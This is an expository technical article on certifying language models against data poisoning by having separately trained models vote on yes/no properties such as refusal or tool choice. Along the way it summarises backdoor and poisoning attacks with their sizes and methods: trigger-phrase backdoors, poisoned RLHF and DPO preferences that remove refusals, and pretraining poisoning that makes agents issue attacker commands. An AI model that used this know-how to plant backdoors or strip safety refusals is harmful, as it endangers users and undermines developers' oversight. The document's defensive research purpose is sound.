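# Certifying refusal, toxicity and other yes/no properties of language models trained on poisoned data

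## How a vote among separately trained models certifies a yes/no property

A poisoning certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a machine-learning system's output on a given input stays the same even if an attacker has tampered with the training data, provided the attacker changed no more than a stated number of examples. Researchers developed such certificates mostly for image classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. The guarantee is much harder to get for language models because they write free text. But much of what people want to know about a model's answer is a yes/no property, such as whether it refuses the request, is toxic, or calls a particular tool. Such a property, true or false of a prompt and its answer, is a predicate. The program or model that reads the answer and decides whether the predicate holds is a predicate classifier, also called a judge or an oracle.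 Once the classifier has turned each answer into a yes or a no, the mathematics for image classifiers applies.

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change a model's behaviour. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from targeted attacks, which change its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks, which make it misbehave whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally on nearly every prompt a tester would think to try.

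An attacker needs few examples to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 250 documents to the training data, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. These were enough to make every model write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

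The same group then fine-tuned an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on data that paired harmful questions with refusals, or with compliant answers if the question contained a trigger. The model learned to refuse unless the trigger was present. Again, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues scored the attack by having GPT-4o mark each answer as a refusal or as compliance, so they were already using a predicate classifier, but to measure the model's behavior rather than to prove anything about it.

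### Why votes on whole texts scatter

The usual way to certify a property is to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among them, so that a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few models. The guarantee is useful only if the models agree by a wide margin, which they rarely do when the output is free text.

Suppose twenty models receive a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's house, and all twenty refuse. One writes "I can't help with that." Another writes "Sorry, I won't assist with a break-in," and a third suggests calling a locksmith if the user is locked out. In a vote on whole texts, the most popular wording might get two votes and the runner-up only one, so a single corrupted model could change the winner. Although the models all refuse, the vote is fragile because they can word a refusal in so many ways.

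Ghitu and Wicker (2026) note in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an answer about 100 tokens long give 50,000 to the power of 100 possible answers. When models vote on whole answers, their votes spread over slight variants. The paper's main remedy is to have the models vote on one token at a time, each continuing from the tokens already chosen. This concentrates the votes, but an attacker who changes an early token also changes the context for every later one. A guarantee for the tenth token therefore has to cover the nine before it, and the certificate for a passage is only as strong as that of its weakest token. Voting on short phrases falls between voting on whole answers and voting on single tokens.

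Voting on a predicate avoids this difficulty because outputs with different wordings can count as the same vote. If twenty models refuse in twenty different wordings, all twenty vote for "refuses". The guarantee does not cover the wording, so a separate release rule determines which of the twenty texts the user receives.

### Deep Partition Aggregation with a predicate

Levine and Feizi (2020) designed the voting scheme for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. NIST lists it among the certified defences against poisoning. Levine and Feizi did not consider generated text, so the version with a yes/no predicate is derived from their theorem and is not a result they published. This version has four steps.

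1. The defender runs every training example through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a piece of data into a whole number, and divides the result by S. The remainder decides which of S disjoint parts, or shards, the example belongs to. For images Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values. For text, any standard hash of the characters would do.
2. The defender trains one model on each shard. These S models are the base models.
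3. Each base model answers the user's prompt, and the predicate classifier turns each answer into a yes or a no.
4. The verdict with more votes wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or deleting one example leaves the others in place and changes exactly one shard. If the defender instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, one insertion at the start of the dataset would move every later example to a different shard and could change all S models.

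Levine and Feizi's theorem requires only that each base model be a deterministic function that takes a shard and an input and returns a label. Training a model on the shard, generating a written answer to the input, and labeling that answer yes or no together form such a function, so the theorem applies without further adaptation.

### The two-label certificate

The attacker may know the data, the hash function, the model architecture and every training setting, and may insert any examples and delete any existing ones. Only the number of insertions and deletions is limited. Levine and Feizi measure the attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, which is the number of examples that appear in one but not the other. The certified radius of a verdict is the largest number of insertions and deletions that provably cannot change it.

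Let v be the number of votes, out of S, for the winning verdict. The losing verdict has S − v votes, so the margin is v − (S − v) = 2v − S. Counting a tie as a loss for the winner, the verdict survives any k changes to the training data if

2v − S ≥ 2k + 1.

If an attacker inserts or deletes k training examples, at most k shards change, because the hash places each example in one shard. Every other shard yields the same model, answer and vote as before, because training, answering and judging are all deterministic. At most k votes can therefore differ. In the worst case, all k move from the winner to the loser, leaving the winner with v − k votes and the loser with S − v + k. The winner is still strictly ahead if 2v − S > 2k, which is the same as 2v − S ≥ 2k + 1 because the quantities are whole numbers.

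In practice a defender reads the radius straight off the vote count:

| Shards (S) | Votes for the winner (v) | Margin (2v − S) | Certified radius (k) | Worst case after k changes | After one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 11 to 9 | 10 to 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 11 to 9 | 10 to 10 |
| 20 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 11 to 9 | 10 to 10 |
| 500 | 480 | 460 | 229 | 251 to 249 | 250 to 250 |

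The last column shows why the radius is not larger. If a single change could flip any shard's vote, an attacker with k + 1 changes could force a tie. The votes alone cannot rule this out, so certifying a larger radius would require examining the base models themselves.

Levine and Feizi's formula treats ties a little differently. It covers any number of labels and gives ties to the label with the lower index, so that label survives one more change when S is even. With two verdicts, the defender can choose to count a tie as "harmful". A "harmless" verdict then has the radius in the table, while a "harmful" verdict from twenty unanimous models survives ten changes instead of nine.

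Even a unanimous vote certifies slightly fewer than S/2 changes, so to rule out an attack with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, a defender would need at least 501 shards in complete agreement. This worst case is very pessimistic because the proof ignores two facts. If the 250 documents were spread evenly over 501 shards, most base models would get one poisoned document or none, and Souly and colleagues failed to plant their backdoor with a hundred. If the attacker instead chose documents that all hashed to the same shard, they would capture only one vote.

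Using more shards raises the largest radius that can be certified but gives each model less training data, so extra shards help only as long as the models still agree with one another. Levine and Feizi's results on images show both effects. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, going from 1,200 to 3,000 shards raised the median certified radius from 448 to 509, even though the accuracy of the individual base models fell from 77% to just under 50%. On CIFAR-10, a harder task with 50,000 small colour photographs, the median radius with 50 shards was 9 and the vote was right on 70% of test images. With 250 shards the median radius fell to 5, and with 1,000 the vote was right less than half the time, so there was no median radius to report.

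### Conditions on the guarantee

The proof requires that a model trained on an untouched shard cast the same vote whether or not other shards are poisoned. Ordinary training breaks this requirement because frameworks shuffle examples, start from random weights and process data in an order that can depend on what else is in the file. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each shard before training and use the shard's number as its random seed. A language model also normally draws each next token at random from a list of likely ones, so the defender has to take the most likely token every time or fix the seed for sampling too. The same applies to the predicate classifier if it is itself a language model.

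The attacker must also be unable to influence the predicate classifier. If the defender trained it on the same poisoned data, one bad example could affect all S votes, and the bound of one vote per change to the training data would no longer hold. A fixed classifier preserves the bound, although its mistakes still affect the votes.

Anything else that the base models share raises the same problem. Few defenders could afford to pretrain hundreds of language models from scratch, so Ghitu and Wicker start every base model from one pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data. The certificate therefore covers only changes to the fine-tuning data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. On 92.7% of triggered test prompts, the resulting 4-billion-parameter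 agent still issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. A backdoor like that would be present in all S base models, and a unanimous vote could reflect it. The defender must also generate and classify S answers per prompt.

The radius counts insertions and deletions. Altering an example counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may hash to a different shard. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine insertions but only four alterations, and a radius of 229 covers 114 alterations.

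One exception, which Levine and Feizi also consider, is an attacker who can change only labels. If the hash ignores the label, a relabelled image stays in its shard, so it affects one vote and counts as one change. By the same reasoning, a defender who fine-tunes on pairs of prompts and answers could hash the prompt alone. If an attacker could rewrite answers but not prompts, each rewritten answer would then count as one change, and a radius of 9 would cover nine of them.

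### Votes from an ensemble that may already be poisoned

This reasoning seems circular because the defender never has the clean dataset. They train on whatever they collected, including any poison, so the votes that go into the formula come from models the attacker may already have corrupted.

As Ghitu and Wicker point out, the method does not assume clean training data. The certificate holds even if the observed dataset is poisoned, because distance between datasets is the same in both directions. Levine and Feizi state their theorem for a clean dataset and a poisoned one, but the proof does not depend on which is which. A radius of k computed from the observed votes means that every dataset within k changes of the observed one leads to the same verdict. If the attacker made at most k changes, this includes the clean dataset.

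Suppose twenty models, each trained on its own shard, vote 15 to 5 for "refuses", which gives a radius of 4. If the attacker inserted four examples, they changed at most four votes, so at least eleven models would have refused without the attack and the verdict would have been the same. If the attacker inserted five, the clean vote could have been a tie, and the guarantee no longer holds. A larger radius means that a false verdict would have required more changes. For a radius of 9, the attacker must have made at least ten. The defender still has to assume a limit on how many examples an attacker could have changed, because the votes cannot provide one.

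### Triggered prompts

Each certificate applies to only one prompt. This matters most for backdoors, since a certificate for a prompt without the trigger doesn't cover the same prompt with the trigger added.

Suppose an attacker has planted a working backdoor in twelve of twenty shards. All twenty models refuse a plain harmful request, and that verdict has a radius of 9. With the trigger added, the twelve corrupted models comply, giving a 12 to 8 vote for "complies" with a radius of 1. The two results are consistent because the radius of 9 applies only to the request without the trigger. Testing on a large set of ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor either. The fine-tuned models of Souly and colleagues, for instance, continued to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

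To protect against backdoors, a defender therefore has to compute a new vote for each incoming prompt, including any trigger it contains. If the attacker had reached only four shards, the triggered prompt would have produced a 16 to 4 vote for "refuses", with a radius of 5. That certificate would be correct, because an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have refused the same triggered prompt. The defender does not need to know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

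Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that partition voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would not work on models trained without poison. Some strings, such as jailbreak prompts, get harmful answers even from clean models. If the trigger is such a string, the clean ensemble would have complied too, and the certificate would guarantee a verdict that was already bad without poison.

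### Stable verdicts and correct ones

More generally, the certificate relates the observed verdict to the one an unpoisoned ensemble would give, not to the right answer. If the clean fine-tuning data contains too few refusals, all twenty base models may comply with a dangerous request. "Complies" then wins by 20 votes to 0 with a radius of 9, so the verdict is a failure even though an attacker with nine changes could not have caused it.

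Levine and Feizi partitioned a training set of handwritten ones and sevens as finely as possible, into 13,007 shards of one labelled image each. They first sorted the images into two clusters by similarity, without using their labels. Each base model then gave a test image the label of its own training image if the two were in the same cluster, and the opposite label if they were not. Changing up to 5,952 labels, nearly 46% of the training set, could not change any verdict. By the two-label formula, this corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images and wrong on the other 4.5%, where the certificates were just as large.

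For this reason, Levine and Feizi measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the vote is both correct and certified against a given number of changes. Measuring this for a predicate requires test prompts that someone has labelled with the correct verdict. A high average radius on unlabelled prompts shows that the base models agree, but not whether they are correct.

### Refinements of the vote

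Later work has tried to get larger certificates from the same scheme, but not all of it helps when there are only two labels. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) observed that a plain vote wastes the ballots of models whose first choice is neither of the two leading labels. It added a second round in which every model chooses between the top two, using the scores it gives to each. In an example with seven models, one poisoned example could overturn the plain vote, but overturning the run-off took two. The method suits votes on tokens, where there are thousands of candidates. With twenty shards of preference data and the model Gemma2-2B, Ghitu and Wicker could certify the first token of the answer against nine changes on about 10% of test prompts with a plain vote, and on 42% with the run-off.

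For a yes/no property, a second round of voting would repeat the first, with the same margin and the same radius, because every model has already chosen between the only two options. Rezaei and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows directly from their definition.

The refinement in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) changes how the data is partitioned rather than how the votes are counted. It splits the data more finely and uses each piece to train several base models, so it does not depend on having many labels, but it requires training many more models. Schemes of this sort may have little room left to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible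 robustness.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes a bigger improvement by dropping the assumption that one change is enough to flip a shard's vote. Its method, EnsembleCert, covers attackers who can change labels but cannot add, remove or edit examples. For each base model, EnsembleCert calculates how many labels in the model's shard an attacker would have to flip to change its vote. It then finds the combination of shards that overturns the majority with the fewest label flips. With many labels this is a knapsack problem, which the paper shows how to solve in polynomial time.

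With two labels, finding the smallest successful attack in this set-up reduces to sorting the shards by how many label flips it takes to change each one's vote. In a 15 to 5 vote, the attacker needs to change five shards to force a tie, and picks the five that take the fewest flips. If each takes three, the attack needs fifteen flips, so the verdict is certified against fourteen. The plain formula would give four.

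On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with one choice of training settings, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips using 10 shards, while the plain formula can certify at most five with that many shards. Splitting the same data into 1,000 shards lowered the median to 173. With fewer shards, each base model trained on more data, which made its vote so much harder to flip that this outweighed having fewer votes. But when Mohgaonkar and colleagues regularised the models only weakly, more shards helped. As the shards shrink, a single label flip becomes enough to change a vote, and EnsembleCert loses its advantage over the plain formula.

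None of this transfers easily to language models. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks but only approximate for real ones. It also assumes that everything in the training data except the labels is clean, including the image features, which a separate network learned from all the unlabelled images together. Someone who poisons fine-tuning data usually writes the text of the examples as well. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only image classifiers. A defender who can't calculate how many poisoned examples it takes to change a fine-tuned language model's vote has to assume that one is enough.

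## Certifying which tool an agent calls

An ordinary program can check some properties of an answer from its text, without a judge. Ghitu and Wicker certify one such property, an agent's choice of tool. An agent is a language model that acts through other software. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function, such as a web search or a bank transfer, and supplies the function's inputs, called arguments. Many tools share a standard interface for these calls, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

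The experiment uses data from *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1.5 million records of language models working through tasks with more than 2,000 real tools on 495 MCP servers. Each record stores the called function's name and arguments in separate fields. The predicate classifier only has to compare two strings to decide whether an answer calls a given tool, so its false positive and false negative rates are both zero. A program can check just as reliably whether a payment exceeds a set limit or a link points to an approved domain.

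The check is exact only for the property as the defender defines it. If that property is "calls the file-deletion tool", the check can miss files deleted in other ways. For example, one of the Toucan servers runs any code the agent sends it, so an agent with access to that server could delete files without calling the file-deletion tool.

### Five hundred models and 150 tools

Ghitu and Wicker kept the 50,000 examples for the top 150 tools and split them into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. One version adapted every layer, and the other froze the first 13 and adapted only the last three.

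| Fine-tuning | Calls to the right tool | Median certified radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single model) | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| LoRA, last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |
| LoRA, all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |

The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another at 0.3 seconds each. Enough parallel hardware would cut the wait to 0.3 seconds, though the total computation would stay the same. The last-three version is faster, presumably because all its models share the first 13 layers, which need to be computed only once. Training the whole ensemble took under two hours on a single GPU.

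### Counting the votes for one harmful tool

With 150 tools to choose from, the ordinary certificate can be needlessly strict. If a user asks for a forecast and the models split between two weather services, switching services is harmless, but the ordinary certificate treats it as a successful attack. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, meaning the output cannot change, from validity, meaning it cannot become one of a list of harmful outputs. Their method for certifying validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), counts the votes an attacker must change to make one chosen harmful label win.

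Suppose that nine of twenty models call weather service A, eight call weather service B, and three call a tool that forwards the user's mailbox to a stranger. A single change could turn 9 to 8 into 8 to 9, so the choice of A has a radius of 0. Making the mailbox tool win takes more work. The attacker's best strategy is to take each vote from whichever weather service is ahead:

| Votes moved | Service A | Service B | Mailbox tool |
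|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Four moves produce a tie, and five produce an outright win. If a tie counts as a success for the attacker, the certificate covers three changes. Taking votes only from A would be less effective, because B would still lead 8 to 7 after four moves.

Rezaei and colleagues use the same arithmetic in the proof for their run-off, where an attacker also has to close two vote gaps at once. Each poisoned model closes one gap by at most two votes and the other by at most one, for a total of three. The mailbox tool starts six votes behind A and five behind B, a total of eleven. Three poisoned models can close at most nine, so the attacker needs at least four.

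The count for any number of labels follows from one condition, which Ghitu and Wicker do not print in this form but which restates the strategy in their proof. Let the harmful label start with t votes and let V(c) be the votes for each other label c. After k moves the harmful label has t + k votes, and the attacker must have brought every other label down to that level or below:

sum over c of max(0, V(c) − t − k) ≤ k.

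The smallest k that satisfies this gives the attacker at least a tie, and the certified radius is one less than that k. In the example, k = 3 fails because the two services are 3 and 2 votes above the level of 6, and k = 4 succeeds because they are 2 and 1 votes above the level of 7.

With two labels, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes V − t ≤ 2k. The attacker fails as long as V − t ≥ 2k + 1, which is the same as the two-label certificate, so TPA does not improve the certificate for a yes/no vote.

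Ghitu and Wicker's own formula, in their Algorithm 1, follows the same strategy but appears to return the wrong quantity. It returns the number of votes the harmful label ends up with, which equals the number of votes moved only if that label starts with none. In the weather example it gives 7 instead of 4. Taken as a number of changes, 7 would certify the verdict against six changes, although five are enough to overturn it. The paper's extension of TPA to several prompts supports this reading, because it uses the same expression for the level at which the competing labels meet and then subtracts the harmful label's starting votes. The single-prompt version should make the same subtraction.

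A defender concerned about only one tool can also skip TPA and vote on the predicate "calls the mailbox tool". In the example, the vote is 17 to 3 against, and the radius rises from 3 to 6 because the mailbox tool now needs half of all the votes rather than just more than any other tool. The larger radius is useful only if the release rule also uses the predicate vote. After five changes, the mailbox tool has eight votes and each weather service has six, so a rule that runs the tool with the most votes would run the mailbox tool, even though the predicate vote is still 12 to 8 against it.

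### The radius of 249

In the Toucan experiment, Ghitu and Wicker treated every valid call other than the ensemble's own as unsafe. The attacker can then target the runner-up, which is the easiest tool to promote, so the targeted count equals the ordinary margin. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest attack over all labels can be found by calculating what each label needs to overtake the current winner. If a third label wins instead, the attacker has still changed the prediction. For this choice of unsafe tools, a correct TPA calculation therefore gives the same radius as the plain vote.

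A unanimous vote of 500 to 0 has a radius of 249, the largest k with 500 ≥ 2k + 1. A single dissenting model would reduce the radius to 248. The median of 249 therefore means that all 500 models called the same tool on at least half of the test prompts. With Levine and Feizi's tie-break, the radius of a unanimous vote would be 250 if the winning label had the lowest index. If the paper's code counts slightly differently, two or three models could have dissented, but not many more.

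The median radius of 163 for the last-three version is harder to interpret because different vote splits could produce it. For example, the winner and runner-up could have 414 and 86 votes, or 350 and 22 with the rest scattered among other tools. The median would also be too high if the code follows the printed formula, which can overstate the radius when other tools also receive votes.

Ghitu and Wicker describe the attacker as modifying 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set. Since an edit normally counts as two changes, a radius of 249 covers only 124 edits, or about 0.25% of the data. Whether this correction applies depends on how the examples were assigned to shards. A hash function would produce shards of uneven size, typically about ten examples above or below 100. If every shard has exactly 100, the examples were probably assigned by their position in a list. Editing an example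 in place would then affect only one shard, so the certificate would cover 249 edits. It would not cover insertions, which could move later examples to other shards.

Some attackers could reach more than even 249 examples. With 50,000 examples for 150 tools, the average tool appears in about 333 examples. Third parties published the servers in Toucan, and the records include the servers' real responses. Someone who controlled one popular server while Xu and colleagues were collecting data could have affected more examples than the radius covers.

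### Certified calls to the wrong tool

With LoRA on all layers, a third of the calls still went to the wrong tool. If such a call has a radius of 249, an attacker limited to 249 changes did not cause the mistake, and deleting 249 poisoned examples would not correct it. The cause must be something else, such as a small model, shards of only 100 examples, or poor examples in the data. Toucan does contain some poor examples. In the record that Xu and colleagues print to illustrate their format, the agent used only a third of the required tools.

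Some of the errors may be harmless, because a strict comparison of tool names marks a call as wrong even if the chosen tool would also work. Xu and colleagues had a language model score each task on whether other available tools could also solve it.

The medians do not show what share of calls were both correct and robust, which Levine and Feizi call certified accuracy. At least half of the calls had the full radius and 33% were wrong, so between 17% and 67% were correct with the full radius. The share would be higher if the wrong calls came mostly from split votes than if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

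Models can also agree without having learned anything. Five hundred untouched copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, decoding deterministically, would call the same tool on every prompt. The formula would give all of those calls a radius of 249, even though 60% of them would be wrong. The full LoRA result is meaningful because accuracy rose from 40% to 67% while the models continued to agree. The last-three version was faster but less accurate and less robust, so this experiment showed no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

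### Arguments of a certified call

A vote on the tool's name does not certify the arguments passed to the tool. Suppose all 500 models call the payment tool, so that the choice of tool has a radius of 249. The payment also needs an account number. If the release rule copies the arguments of the first model that voted with the majority, one poisoned example in that model's shard may be enough to send the money to a different account. The poisoned model still calls the payment tool, so the vote remains 500 to 0. The certificate for the name is still correct, but it does not protect the account number. For a tool that runs shell commands, the argument determines everything the tool does.

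*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) studies attacks that change a tool call's parameters but not the tool. Its benchmark has 144 paired cases in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and an attack succeeds if the attacker's chosen value appears in the executed call. A poisoning certificate would not cover these attacks, because they arrive in content the agent reads while working, not in its training data. But they show that an agent can pass a check on the tool's name and still do what the attacker wants.

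The defender could instead have the models vote on the whole call, name and arguments together. This works for arguments with one standard form, such as account numbers or dates, but fails for free text such as the body of an email. Clean models word the same message differently, which splits their votes, so three poisoned models that agree on one message could beat seventeen clean ones. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on agents with poisoned memory, calls this the consistent minority effect. In its experiments, voting on a verdict instead of the string cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8%.

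Voting on each argument separately avoids splitting the vote among calls that differ in only some arguments, and the completed call is as robust as its least robust argument. But the result may be a call that no model made. If three models book "Paris, Monday, aisle", "Paris, Tuesday, window" and "Rome, Monday, window", the winning arguments are Paris, Monday and window. It is often better to vote on another exact predicate, such as whether the recipient is already in the user's address book. Each predicate has its own vote and radius, and doesn't constrain the rest of the call.

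Free arguments also weaken the certificates for later steps. Many tasks in Toucan take several calls, and the agent chooses each call after reading the previous result. If an attacker can alter the argument of the first call, the tool may return a different result, and the models then vote on a second prompt that the original certificate does not cover. To certify a sequence of tool names, the defender therefore has to keep the arguments fixed as well, or show that the next choice of tool does not depend on what the earlier call returned.

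## Certifying refusal after poisoned preference training

A refusal has no fixed form, so a program can't check for one by comparing two strings, as it can with a tool's name. Attackers also have an obvious reason to remove this behaviour. Chat models learn when to refuse largely from preference data, where each example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer an annotator preferred. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a widely used public collection of this data, for training models to be helpful and harmless.

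Developers use such data in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on the annotators' preferences to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

### How poisoned preferences remove refusals

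Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this attack on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with two LLaMA-2 models. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. For the backdoor to persist in the finished chat model, they had to poison about 5% of the pairs, or some 2,100. An attack limited to prompts about murder worked at 3%.

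Poisoning DPO may take less data, as little as 0.5% according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on backdoors. But Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds on the number of poisoned pairs for simplified learners, and their results tend to favour DPO. The further the attacker's intended behaviour is from the starting model's, the closer DPO stays to the starting model compared with RLHF.

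A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs taught models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO, the models preferred the poisoned answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, a Pythia model wrote such answers only 30% of the time and a Qwen model 7%. A test for poisoning therefore has to check the answers a model writes, as a predicate classifier does, and not only how it ranks existing answers.

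In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in several OpenAI models with only ten harmless-looking preference pairs. The attacker supplied the whole dataset, so partition voting would have had no clean shards.

### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Splitting a dataset into twenty shards leaves each shard with about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, but they make up roughly the same proportion of each shard as of the whole dataset. How much this protects a model in practice depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain proportion.

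In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, the number of poisoned examples matters most. Souly and colleagues showed this by attacking refusal in datasets with 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion for RLHF, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts. Their attack worked less well after two passes over data with 3% poison than after one pass over data with 5%, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, so the test does not separate the effect of the share of poison from that of the number of distinct poisoned examples.

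Each base model will be harder to corrupt than a single model trained on everything if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but just as exposed if it depends on their share of the training data. The certificate is valid in both cases because it already assumes that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt the base model trained on a shard.

### Splitting preference pairs among shards

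Levine and Feizi's proof also applies to preference data if the defender treats each pair, with its prompt and label, as one training example. As with other labels, reversing the preference on an existing pair counts as a single change only if the hash ignores the preference.

A radius of 9 is small when one annotator may label hundreds of pairs. If the defender knows who labelled each pair, they could hash the annotator's identity instead of the pair. All of one annotator's pairs would then go into the same shard, and by the same proof a radius of 9 would cover nine dishonest annotators, however many pairs each supplied. This only helps if an attacker cannot open many accounts.

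With RLHF, the defender would also need a separate reward model for each shard, because a shared one could pass the effect of one poisoned pair to every base model. DPO avoids this problem and takes less compute, so it is easier to certify.

### Ghitu and Wicker's alignment experiment

Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 shards and used DPO to train 20 copies each of OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. The copies then voted on every token of the answer. The experiment has no refusal classifier. Its nearest equivalents are two measures of the first token:

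- First-token stability is the share of test prompts on which k changes to the data cannot alter the first token.
- First-token validity is the share on which k changes cannot turn the first token into the opening token of a particular harmful answer. Ghitu and Wicker took these answers from HH-RLHF and calculated the radii with Targeted Partition Aggregation.

| Model | Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
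|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, plain vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| | Validity | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plain vote | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% |
| | Validity | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plain vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |
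| | Validity | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

With twenty shards, a plain vote certifies a token against nine changes only if all twenty models choose it. The Gemma2-2B copies all began their answers with the same token on fewer than one prompt in ten. Certifying against one change (k = 1) takes a lead of only three votes, which the copies reached on 86% of prompts.

The differences between the three models may come from the training settings, though three models are too few to tell. OLMo-1B, the most stable, had a learning rate one-fifth that of the other two. Gemma2-2B, the least stable, had the largest LoRA scaling factor, which multiplies the effect of the trained matrices. Copies that stay close to their common starting point will agree more often, whatever they have learned about refusing.

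Validity stays near 100% up to k = 5 because an attacker must change many votes before a harmful token that starts with none can win. If the twenty votes split evenly between two other tokens, the attacker needs seven changes to force a tie. If they split 7, 7 and 6 among three tokens, five changes are enough. The error in the printed formula may make the published figures somewhat too high. The models sampled their tokens at a low temperature, so all these certificates depend on fixed random seeds.

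Using a collective certificate, Ghitu and Wicker report much higher validity, above 92% at k = 9 for every model. The certificate covers a batch of 100 prompts and uses the fact that one attacker has to overturn all of them with the same few changes. The printed optimisation problem does not support these results. It maximises the share of prompts that the attacker overturns, but in the theorem that maximum is the share that survives. Another condition is also reversed, so the attacker can use only the shards that already vote for the harmful token, which an attacker has no reason to change. The code may not contain these errors, but the figures are not safe to rely on until someone has checked it.

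The paper also concludes that supervised fine-tuning gives more secure models than DPO. However, its supervised experiment, on tool calls, used a different task, different models and 500 shards instead of 20. Models that choose among 150 tool names would probably agree more often than models that write free text, regardless of how they were trained.

### An attack on every shard

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the twenty-model ensemble against a real attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs so that a trigger question would make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. At that rate every shard contains poison, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Voting on each token still cut the attack's success rate from as much as 48.9% for a single model to at most 5.7% for the ensemble.

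The vote may not account for the whole result. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker gave the single model 5,000 training steps and each base model only 250. Each base model was therefore trained on about one-twentieth as many poisoned pairs, although their share was the same. The result would be expected if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but shorter training alone might also have weakened the backdoors. Testing one base model without the vote would help separate these explanations.

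### What the first token misses

Ghitu and Wicker chose the first token because many jailbreaks work by changing "Sorry, I cannot help" to "Sure, I can help". The opening strongly affects the rest of the answer. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that several earlier fine-tuning attacks failed when an unattacked model supplied the first few tokens. But it also describes fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, that open with a refusal and then answer the harmful request.

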